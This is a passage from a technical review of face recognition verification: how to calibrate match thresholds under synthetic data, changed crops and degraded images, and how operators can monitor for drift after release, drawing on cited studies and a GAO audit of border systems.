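On MORPH, a collection of about 400,000 police mugshots, even the recommended intervals were sometimes too narrow. This may be because mugshots taken on the same day share a camera and lighting, so pairs with no person in common are still not fully independent. A trial that photographs all its volunteers in one room could have the same problem.

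### Thresholds from synthetic faces

A large sample does not help if it comes from the wrong kind of image. The EES rules set accuracy targets for the central system but do not tell member states how to choose thresholds for their own checks of travellers against their passports. Privacy law and logistics often keep authorities from using real travellers' photographs to choose these thresholds. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) tests whether computer-generated faces could replace those photographs.

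The face model was a small version of EdgeFace that scores 99.80% on LFW. Apila calibrated it on two synthetic collections, each with 100 million impostor pairs. FLUXSyn-ID has 14,889 invented people, each with a document-style portrait and more varied "live" images. Syn-Multi-PIE has 10,000 invented people in different poses and lighting. For an FMR of 0.10%, the threshold was 0.492 on FLUXSyn-ID and 0.640 on Syn-Multi-PIE.

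The next table shows what happened when Apila applied the FLUXSyn-ID thresholds to Syn-Multi-PIE.

| Target FMR | Actual FMR | Actual divided by target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 2.390% | 24 |
| 0.05% | 1.558% | 31 |
| 0.01% | 0.574% | 57 |
| 0.001% | 0.132% | 132 |

The threshold missed stricter targets by a wider margin because the relative difference between the two collections is largest in the extreme tail of the impostor scores.

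Combining the collections did not solve the problem. The combined threshold for an FMR of 0.10% was 0.567. On Syn-Multi-PIE, a threshold of 0.570 gave an FMR of 0.574%, so the combined threshold must give almost six times the target rate there, even though Syn-Multi-PIE supplied part of the calibration data. A bank that calibrates on a mixture of all its customers' images could likewise meet its target on average and miss it badly for one type of phone.

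The synthetic thresholds were too strict on real photographs. Apila used Color FERET, which contains portraits taken in controlled conditions of 994 people, and frontal pictures of 500 people from CFPW, a collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the FNMR.

| Target FMR | Syn-Multi-PIE threshold, Color FERET | Syn-Multi-PIE threshold, CFPW | Combined threshold, Color FERET | Combined threshold, CFPW |
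|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 14.2% |
| 0.05% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 0.1% | 19.1% |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 48.8% | 0.5% | 32.8% |
| 0.001% | 5.9% | 67.6% | 2.6% | 53.0% |

At the EES target of 0.05%, FNMR at both thresholds would meet the 1% limit with the controlled portraits but far exceed it with the everyday ones.

Many of these rejections were unnecessary. With a target of 0.10%, the actual FMR on CFPW was 0.0005% or less at every threshold, at least 200 times lower than the target. A lower threshold would have accepted more genuine pairs and still met the target. The thresholds were probably too high because the model gives pairs of different invented people higher similarity scores than pairs of different real people. The average impostor score was 0.107 in FLUXSyn-ID and 0.199 in Syn-Multi-PIE, but only 0.015 in both real collections.

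The FLUXSyn-ID thresholds worked well on Color FERET, even though their FMRs were far from the targets. The threshold for a 0.01% FMR rejected just 0.03% of genuine pairs, because genuine scores in the controlled portraits were high enough for the threshold error not to matter.

Apila tested one small model, and neither collection of real images comes from a border. The cautious approach is therefore to use synthetic faces to set a provisional threshold, then check it on real images from the place of use and leave a safety margin.

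### Thresholds carried over to a different crop

The tests of whole-head images did not show whether a service that loosened its crops but kept its threshold would reject its customers or accept strangers. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) provides evidence on strangers. It surveys 13 methods that alter photographs to prevent face recognition, and finds that ten were evaluated with the same four thresholds, one for each of four face models. The thresholds date to at least 2021 and are meant to give an FMR of 1%.

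The team checked them on 500 unaltered portraits from the FFHQ collection, preparing each portrait both as an aligned face crop and as the whole photograph shrunk to the same size.

| Model | Inherited threshold | Correct threshold, aligned crops | Correct threshold, whole images | FMR with inherited threshold, aligned crops | FMR with inherited threshold, whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
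| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

Whole images of different people score higher because they have similar backgrounds and framing. This barely changes FaceNet's false match rate but makes MobileFace's almost seven times as high, so a developer cannot correct for a new crop by adding the same amount to every model's threshold.

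The 500 portraits form 124,750 pairs, but Parlayıcı and colleagues treat the sample size as 500 because the pairs share images. FFHQ does not identify the people pictured, so a few "impostor" pairs may show the same person. The team therefore repeated the test on CelebA-HQ, which does identify them, using one photograph per person. The FMR was 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops and 1.5% to 8.9% on whole images, so mislabelled pairs do not explain the difference. A bank would set a target FMR well below 1%, and the study does not show how far the actual FMR would be from a target that strict.

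### One threshold for sharp and tiny faces

In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) studied how image quality changes the best threshold for a 1:N search. Their system had to decide whether the person in a probe was in the gallery. They used mugshots from MORPH and degraded the probes by blurring them or by shrinking them to 18 by 18 or 14 by 14 pixels and then enlarging them.

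They used good images to set a fixed threshold of 0.495, where the system missed enrolled people and accepted strangers equally often. They also found the threshold that balanced the two errors for each kind of image, which a real operator could not do without knowing the correct answers. The table gives results for the gallery they used to set the fixed threshold, which has two images of each of 12,926 people.

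| Probe images | Best threshold | Enrolled people accepted at 0.495 | Enrolled people accepted at best threshold | Strangers rejected at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.495 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Blurred | 0.368 | 33.0% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | 0.373 | 33.0% | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| 14 by 14 pixels | 0.322 | 0.9% | 64.4% | 65.1% |

Image quality mattered far more than gallery size. Across nine galleries, the fixed threshold accepted 98.9% of enrolled people with good images in one gallery and 99.8% in the rest. With 14-by-14 images, it accepted between 0.6% and 1.7%. The best threshold ranged across the galleries from 0.455 to 0.519 for good images and from 0.296 to 0.333 for 14-by-14 images.

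Lowering the threshold made the system accept many enrolled people it had previously rejected, but it also made the system accept strangers. At a threshold of 0.495, the system rejected essentially every stranger with a 14-by-14 image. At the best threshold for each gallery, it rejected only 62% to 72% of them.

These figures exaggerate the problem for verification. In the gallery above, each stranger had 25,852 chances to match somebody. If those comparisons were independent, an acceptance rate of 35% per search would mean an FMR of about 1 in 60,000 per comparison, which is within NIST's limit for 1:1. By the same calculation, 0.495 is a far stricter threshold than a 1:1 service would need. A bank could set a lower threshold and would probably reject a smaller share of its customers when images got worse.

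### Agreement between models

Pangelinan and colleagues also tested a method without a score threshold. Ten face models search the same gallery, and the system treats the probe as enrolled only if all ten rank the same person first. An enrolled person should rank first in every search, while a stranger's closest lookalike will often differ between models.

With 14-by-14 images, all ten models agreed on a match for 28% to 46% of enrolled people and only about 2% to 3% of strangers. When they agreed on a match for an enrolled person, it was correct at least 97% of the time. The best threshold accepted more enrolled people, but the top candidate was correct in only 66% to 84% of those cases. The two methods had almost the same overall accuracy on degraded images. On good images, requiring agreement was up to four percentage points less accurate, because the models sometimes agreed on an enrolled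 person who looked like the stranger.

The number of models controls the balance between rejecting enrolled people and accepting strangers. With 14-by-14 images and one gallery image per person, using two models instead of ten raised the share of enrolled people accepted from 28% to 52% but lowered the share of strangers rejected from 98% to 75%.

The ten models were all versions of AdaFace with the same design and training data, differing only in their random starting values. More varied models might disagree more often. The study also used artificial damage, photographs of Black men only, and galleries about a thousand times smaller than NIST's largest. A bigger gallery contains more close lookalikes, and all ten models might agree on one of them.

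The method needs a ranking, but a 1:1 check has only one reference. A service could create a ranking by adding the customer's reference to a panel of strangers' photographs and checking whether every model ranks it first. Pangelinan and colleagues did not test this, and an impostor who looked more like the customer than like anyone on the panel could still pass.

### Recalibrating on local images

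A service can set its threshold using impostor pairs, which are easy to make from its own images. Under the EES rules, the system measures its FMR by comparing a traveller's image with images of other people picked at random from the database, where any match is an error. A bank could compare each customer's selfie with other customers' card portraits. A thousand customers would give 999,000 pairs that reflect the phones, crops and card scans the bank actually receives, although the effective sample is much smaller because the same customers appear in many pairs.

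The bank doesn't need to confirm who the customers are, as long as they are different people. A fraudster with several accounts would add high-scoring same-person pairs to the impostor set, which would raise the threshold. Someone should inspect the highest-scoring pairs before the bank uses the threshold.

Random pairs also underestimate the risk from impostors who resemble the customer in sex, race and age, as the 2025 DHS trial found. Grother and colleagues advise setting the threshold to limit false matches in the demographic group with the highest rate, although this raises the FNMR for everyone.

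Local recalibration would correct the errors found by Apila and by Parlayıcı and colleagues, because the impostor scores had shifted in both studies. It cannot help much when poor images lower genuine scores into the range of impostor scores. A single threshold can still miss its target for a small group of images, as Apila's combined threshold did.

### Different thresholds for different image quality

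To deal with small groups of difficult images, a service can sort pairs by the quality of both images and calibrate each group separately:

T(q) = Q_impostor(1 − α | quality q)

The target α stays the same in every group, but the threshold should go up for some pairs, such as those with masks on both faces, which raised the FMR in NIST's tests.

Lowering the threshold for poor images instead will let more impostors pass if impostor scores have not fallen along with genuine scores. It can still be tempting, because customers complain about rejections. The next table uses the poor images from the earlier two-distribution example, in which genuine scores fall and impostor scores do not change.

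| Threshold for poor images | FNMR | FMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.348 (unchanged) | 20% | 0.01% |
| 0.296 | 10% | 0.10% |
| 0.253 | 5% | 0.57% |
| 0.171 | 1% | 6.6% |

Halving the rejections makes false matches ten times as common. Bringing the FNMR down to 1% lets in about one impostor in 15. An impostor could also sit in a dark room to qualify for the lower threshold.

Lower thresholds also help people who use a passport photograph that blends two faces. Apila tested 2,175 such blends. The system accepted 41% of them as the person they resembled less when it used the FLUXSyn-ID threshold for an FMR of 0.01%, and 73% when it used the threshold for 0.10%.

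If each group has its own threshold, confirming an FMR of 1 in 10,000 takes at least 30,000 independent impostor pairs per group, and images of rare conditions are scarce. A service with little data would do better to use two or three broad groups and keep the normal threshold, or a higher one, wherever it cannot measure the FMR.

### Normalising the score

Score normalisation adjusts each score instead of the threshold. The system compares the probe with a panel of strangers' photographs as well as with the customer's reference, and calculates

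s′ = (s − μ) / σ

where s is the score against the reference, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores against the panel. Suppose that a clear selfie and a blurred one both score 0.45 against their references. If the clear selfie averages 0.05 against the panel, with a standard deviation of 0.08, its normalised score is 5.0. If the blurred one averages 0.20 with the same deviation, its normalised score is only 3.1, because it resembles everybody.

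This corrects for shifts that affect all of a probe's scores, such as the rise Parlayıcı and colleagues saw with whole images, and it doesn't require the service to identify the fault. It does little for a dark selfie whose genuine score has fallen while its scores against strangers have stayed the same.

The formula also assumes that the tail of the impostor scores keeps its shape when the mean and spread change. Some researchers model the tail directly with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values. Pangelinan and colleagues object that these methods still need a cut-off and that their assumptions may not hold in new conditions. A service would have to measure the FMR of its normalised scores on its own images, as it would for raw scores.

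### Sending uncertain cases to another check

A service can also use two thresholds. It accepts scores above the upper one, rejects scores below the lower one, and sends everyone in between to a different check. The total FMR is then

FMR_total = FMR_upper + (share of impostors in the band) × (share of those that the second check accepts)

Suppose the service, with the same poor images, keeps 0.348 as its upper threshold and uses 0.253 as the lower one. About 15% of genuine customers fall in the band, 5% fail outright, and 0.56% of impostors reach the second check. If that check wrongly passes 1% of them, the total FMR rises from 0.01% to about 0.016%. Reducing the lower threshold to 0.171 would cut outright rejections to 1% of genuine customers, but 6.5% of impostors would reach the second check and the total FMR would be about 0.075%, so a wide band requires a very accurate second check.

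Another person looking at the same two photographs may not be accurate enough. In a study included in the NIST slides from Grother and colleagues, forensic examiners, other trained reviewers and people with a natural talent for faces performed about equally well as groups, but accuracy varied widely within each group, and some individuals made no errors. A bank that relies on human reviewers should test each of them on photo pairs with known answers, including lookalikes and poor images.

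The second check can also use new information, such as a fingerprint or the digital portrait on a passport chip instead of a scanned card.

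## Monitoring after release

A threshold that meets its target at release can miss it a month later, for instance after a phone maker changes its camera software or a bank starts accepting a new kind of identity card. Operators rarely know who their users really are, so they have to look for such changes in records the system already produces.

### What the logs can show

For each attempt, a system can record the similarity score, the decision, the image quality score and whether the software found a usable face. If the operator links attempts by the same person, the system can also count retries. A change in any of these signals can have several causes.

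| Signal | Possible fault | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More failures to acquire | A broken camera or a faulty detector update | More people using the app for the first time |
| More rejections | More false non-matches | More impostors |
| Lower similarity scores | Poorer selfies or a changed crop | More users with phones that always scored lower |
| More retries | More genuine users failing | A new screen that makes retrying easier |
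| Lower quality scores | Dark or blurred selfies | An update to the quality software |

Overall figures can hide a serious fault that affects only a small group of attempts, so an operator should record the device, camera, software version and site with every attempt and compare each group's results with its own past results. The version record should cover the face detector and the quality check as well as the face model, since an update to any of them can change the scores.

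Privacy rules may limit what an operator keeps. Nextgov/FCW reports that the Transportation Security Administration's CAT-2 machines do not store data automatically. An operator that deletes the photographs can still keep scores and version numbers, but will find it harder to work out why the scores changed.

### The acceptance rate

The simplest figure to watch is the share of attempts that the system accepts. If a share p of attempts comes from impostors, then

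acceptance rate = (1 − p) × (1 − FNMR) + p × FMR

where FNMR is the false non-match rate and FMR is the false match rate. The table starts from a hypothetical service and changes one value at a time.

| What changes | Impostor share | FNMR | FMR | Attempts accepted | Impostors accepted per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 1 |
| FNMR triples | 1% | 3% | 0.01% | 96.03% | 1 |
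| Impostor share triples | 3% | 1% | 0.01% | 96.03% | 3 |
| FMR rises a hundredfold | 1% | 1% | 1% | 98.02% | 100 |

Acceptance falls to the same 96.03% whether the system is rejecting more honest customers or stopping more fraudsters. Lowering the threshold in response would help customers if the FNMR had risen, but would let more fraudsters through during a wave of fraud.

The hundredfold rise in FMR is the most dangerous change in the table, but it raises acceptance by only 0.01 percentage points. An operator could distinguish that rise from chance only after about 8 million attempts, and only if nothing else changed in the meantime, whereas a two-point drop in acceptance would stand out after a few hundred. Victims seldom report false matches, so the operator has to measure the FMR separately, using impostor pairs made from its own recent images.

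### A test for changed scores

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test, compares the whole distribution of scores in two periods. For every score x, it takes the share of attempts below x in each period and finds the largest difference:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of two periods. With n attempts in each period and no real change, D exceeds 1.36 × √(2/n) about 5% of the time. For 1,000 attempts per period, that limit is 6.1 percentage points. In this invented example, the system's match threshold is 0.35.

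| Score | Attempts below it, reference week | Attempts below it, new week | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2% | 3% | 1 |
| 0.50 | 5% | 9% | 4 |
| 0.60 | 16% | 25% | 9 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 57% | 7 |
| 0.80 | 84% | 87% | 3 |

The nine-point gap is above the limit, so the test raises an alarm. Rejections rose only from 2% to 3%, which could easily be chance in a sample this small. The histogram therefore gives an earlier warning, while most of the falling scores are still above the threshold.

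False alarms become a problem when an operator runs many tests. Twenty phone models at five sites make 100 groups, and testing each one daily at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms a day. To reduce this to about one a year, the operator would have to raise the limit to about 10.6 points, and would then miss the change in the example. As a compromise, the operator could act only on groups that trigger an alarm two days in a row. This would cut false alarms to about one every four days if the daily results were independent, but they are partly dependent because both days are compared with the same reference week.

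With a million attempts in each period, the limit falls to 0.19 points, and harmless differences between weekdays and weekends may exceed it. An operator can avoid reacting to these differences by also requiring a minimum gap that it considers worth investigating.

The test also barely detects changes in impostors' scores. If impostors make 1% of attempts, a change in their scores can move D by at most one percentage point, even if every impostor starts to score above the threshold.

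An operator can apply the same test to measures of the images, such as brightness or blur. A change in these measures is a reason to check accuracy, but it does not show how much accuracy has fallen. Nakamura found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as blur increases, so the same extra blur could be harmless on one phone and cause many rejections on another whose pictures were already blurry.

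### Error rates from scores alone

To find out whether errors have increased, the operator needs some information about true identities. Researchers have tried to manage with very little. Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012), in *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*, treat a histogram of scores as the sum of two curves. Applied to face verification, their model is

p(s) = π × p₁(s) + (1 − π) × p₀(s)

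where p₁ describes genuine scores, p₀ describes impostor scores, and π is the share of genuine pairs. The software looks for the share and the curve shapes that best explain all the scores. Where someone has supplied the true answer for a pair, the software uses only the curve for that answer. The area of p₁ below the threshold is then the estimated FNMR, and the area of p₀ above it is the estimated FMR.

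Welinder and colleagues tested the method on pedestrian detectors and other simple classifiers. For one detector, 10 labels were enough for an estimate close to the truth. They also used the fitted curves to find a threshold likely to meet chosen limits on new data. The method's estimates were biased for a digit classifier whose scores did not follow the assumed curves.

In *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Bias Benchmarking in Face Recognition*, Chouldechova, Deng and colleagues adapted the method to faces without using identity labels. The curves from the earlier work fitted face scores badly in the tails, where strict thresholds lie, so the team replaced them with curves that can have heavier tails and different widths on the left and right. The method needs only the scores and a rough idea of π, so a bank could have an outside expert run it without sharing photographs.

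On Racial Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs sorted by ethnic group, the estimates were close to the true error rates. On the MORPH mugshots, the method overestimated the FNMR and underestimated the FMR, and the true values fell outside its uncertainty ranges. Its estimates still showed correctly that the models recognised women less accurately than men. The same type of curve fitted the MORPH scores well when the team supplied every label, so the errors came from separating same-person scores from different-person scores without labels.

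Chouldechova and colleagues suggest labelling the pairs with borderline scores, though people may find those pairs hard to judge too. Having some labels does not guarantee a better estimate. Another method, which used 256 labelled pairs, estimated overall accuracy well, but its FNMR estimates at an FMR of 0.1% had larger errors than those from the method that used no labels.

Distribution shift can also violate the assumption that genuine and impostor scores each form one smooth curve. In the hypothetical service, genuine users and impostors each account for about half of the rejections. If a camera fault pushed another 2% of genuine scores down among the impostor scores, the histogram would look almost the same as if the impostor share had risen from 1% to 3%. The software could then report a surge in fraud and an unchanged FNMR. Making impostor pairs from the bank's own images would determine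 the shape of p₀, but it would not show whether the low-scoring users were genuine or impostors.

### Approximate labels

*A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that labels photographs by searching the web for a person's name. These labels are often wrong because some results show other people. To correct them, several face recognition services score the similarity of every pair of photographs found under that name. Photographs of the right person form a group with high scores, and the software takes the largest such group to be that person. It discards names with no clear group or more than one, and settles disagreements between services by majority vote.

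The team tested five commercial cloud services on recent photographs of celebrities and Olympic athletes. To check the method, one researcher labelled the photographs by hand, which took about 200 hours. The automatic labels agreed with the manual ones for about 99.5% of the celebrity photographs and 97.8% of the athlete photographs. The method slightly underestimated error rates, partly because it discarded difficult names, but it led to the same conclusions as the manual labels about which services were more accurate.

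An operator could repeat the test on a cloud service to check whether the supplier had changed its model. Web photographs would not reveal a change in the operator's own cameras or customers. To detect such a change, a bank might group the selfies from each account in the same way, since most of them should show the account holder. Knott and colleagues did not test this. The method may also fail in some of the conditions that most worry operators, because it depends on scores that form two clear peaks. Knott and colleagues warn that this makes it unsuitable for very small images, surgical masks, identical twins and large age gaps.

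### Audits and staged attempts

A labelled audit establishes the true identity behind a sample of attempts, for example by asking customers to visit a branch or present a passport chip. If the bank in the acceptance-rate example audited 1,000 random attempts, it would find about ten false non-matches and only about ten impostors. It could narrow the FNMR to a range of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, but would learn almost nothing about the FMR from so few impostors.

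Auditing only rejections takes much less work and can still explain a fall in acceptance. About 75% of rejected attempts would come from genuine users if the FNMR had tripled, compared with about 24% if the impostor share had tripled. In a random sample of 50 rejections, that would be about 37 genuine users or about 12. However, fraudsters won't respond to the audit, and neither will some honest customers who have given up, so a bank that counted every non-respondent as an impostor would underestimate its FNMR.

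Staged attempts avoid the problem of unknown identities. Testers try to verify themselves with their own cards and with each other's, using the phones and software versions that customers use. A small team can find a serious fault quickly. If a phone's FNMR had risen to 20%, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of 20 testers would fail to match their own card. At an FNMR of 3%, the chance would be 46%, but it would be 18% even at the normal rate of 1%, so one failure would be weak evidence of a fault.

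The operator can also keep a fixed set of labelled image pairs and run it through every new version of the software. Because the images never change, any difference in the scores must come from the software. But the fixed set cannot reveal problems with new cameras, and staged attempts can miss problems that occur only in customers' homes.

### The Stanford protocol

*Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (Ho, Black and colleagues, 2020) sets out a protocol for testing face recognition in a new setting. It separates two reasons why a system can perform differently there. Domain shift is a difference in the images, such as lighting, cropping or the people pictured. Institutional shift is a difference in how people use the results, which can occur even when the images and software are identical. In the paper's example, Amazon advised police to use a 99% confidence threshold with its software,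 but one sheriff's office said it neither set nor used a threshold.

For domain shift, Ho and colleagues recommend several steps:

- Suppliers publish their training and test images, or at least a large random sample. To stop a supplier from choosing flattering examples, it could first publish a digital fingerprint of every image and let the buyer pick which ones to see.
- Buyers test the system on labelled images from their own setting, keep some of those images away from the supplier, and set pass marks before the system goes live.
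- Suppliers issue detailed notes with every release, including changes to the training data, and buyers test again after a change and at regular intervals.

If a supplier cannot release its images, it could let buyers calculate a statistical distance between those images and their own. Ho and colleagues mention two measures of this distance, maximum mean discrepancy and Kullback–Leibler divergence, but say more research is needed to establish how useful these comparisons are. They also stress that comparing images does not replace measuring accuracy on labelled images.

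Randomised tests of human decisions are a recommended way to check for institutional shift. In a police line-up, for instance, some officers would learn that software had chosen a candidate and others would not. If those who knew were more willing to declare a match, they would be relying too much on the software. Another test shuffles the confidence scores to see whether they affect people's decisions. A bank could adapt these tests for staff who review uncertain selfies, using pairs with known answers so that false scores don't affect real customers.

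Ho and colleagues let the buyer decide the pass marks, sample sizes and timing of repeat tests. They do not endorse particular statistical methods because the research is changing quickly. They suggest that buyers make testing a condition of the contract, and that suppliers may need to sell an ongoing service instead of a finished product. Without such a contract, a bank may have no right to receive release notes or advance warning of a new model.

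### Responding to an alarm

The operator's first task is to find out which attempts the problem affects. *Facial Recognition* (2020), an audit of US border and airport systems by the Government Accountability Office, describes a flight on which auditors saw the boarding system fail to match about 25% of travellers, even after repeated attempts. After the auditors reported this, US Customs and Border Protection checked other flights at the airport and found the same pattern. It traced the fault to the lighting in one terminal and worked with the airport to correct it. These systems search a gallery of the flight's passengers (1:N), but the same approach would work for verification.

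After finding the affected group, the operator can test labelled pairs from it to see which error rate has changed. If genuine scores have fallen because the images are dark, better lighting or advice to the user may solve the problem. If impostor scores have risen since the crop changed, the operator can restore the old crop or recalibrate the threshold. Retraining or replacing the model makes sense when the images still contain enough detail but the model cannot use it.

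A temporary measure can protect users during the investigation. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that when the face detector in a prototype for the TSA PreCheck lane missed some faces, the agency added a manual photo step while it evaluated new algorithms. The step took two to three seconds, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. A bank could send everyone with an affected phone to another check.

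Before switching to a new model, the operator can run it in parallel, letting it score real attempts while the old one still makes the decisions. Both models then score the same images, so a change in the number of impostors cannot explain a difference between them. If they disagree on 400 of 100,000 attempts, labelling those 400 is enough to show which makes fewer errors, because any errors they may make on the rest are the same. Parallel running does not work for a change to the camera screen, because each user sees only one version. The operator would have to assign users to the old and new screens at random.

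To be able to roll back a new model, the operator needs to store the old one together with its threshold and its embeddings of the reference images. Embeddings from different models are generally not comparable, so restoring the old model alone could make every comparison meaningless. If the new version let impostors open accounts, those accounts stay open after a rollback until someone reviews them. The old version may also do no better than the new one if a phone maker's update caused the fault.

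### What operators have published

The GAO audit gives one of the most detailed public accounts of monitoring. In 2020, CBP had five analysts monitoring the performance of its boarding system, which was in use at 27 airports. Each week they reviewed two randomly chosen flights per airport. They also received weekly automated reports on match rates, but had no automatic alert for when performance fell below a required level.

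This sampling found one fault, a camera system that produced mirror-image photographs the matching software could not process. But GAO warned that a problem in one terminal could go unnoticed for days or weeks. If a tenth of an airport's flights left from a badly lit terminal, a random sample of two flights a week would include a flight from that terminal in only 19% of weeks, and it would take about five weeks on average to sample one.

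CBP officials said they were confident that they did not need closer monitoring because match rates were consistently high for the photographs they captured. In an operational test in 2019, the system correctly matched 98% of the travellers it photographed and wrongly matched 0.0092%, but it photographed only about 80% of those it should have. It missed the others because cameras failed, staff set up some gates incorrectly, and airline agents skipped families and people in wheelchairs to save time.

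By April 2021, CBP had added automatic reports for each airport and flight, which it also sent to airlines. It had alerts for system outages and for flights with no gallery of photographs, and it kept the weekly samples. It dropped the 97% target without fixing the shortfall in photographs, saying it could not require airlines to photograph every traveller. Its parent department approved the change in 2022.

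Other published accounts give less detail. According to ExecutiveGov, the Department of Homeland Security said it would continue to monitor CBP's face matching because its test could detect only performance differences of 5% or more. Nextgov/FCW reports that the department's scientists independently analyse data from limited field tests of the CAT-2 machines. Published records from British and EU borders include no error rate for face matching. There appears to be no public record of which drift tests banks, phone makers and sellers of remote identity checks run, how often those tests raise false alarms, or how often a company has had to withdraw a new model.
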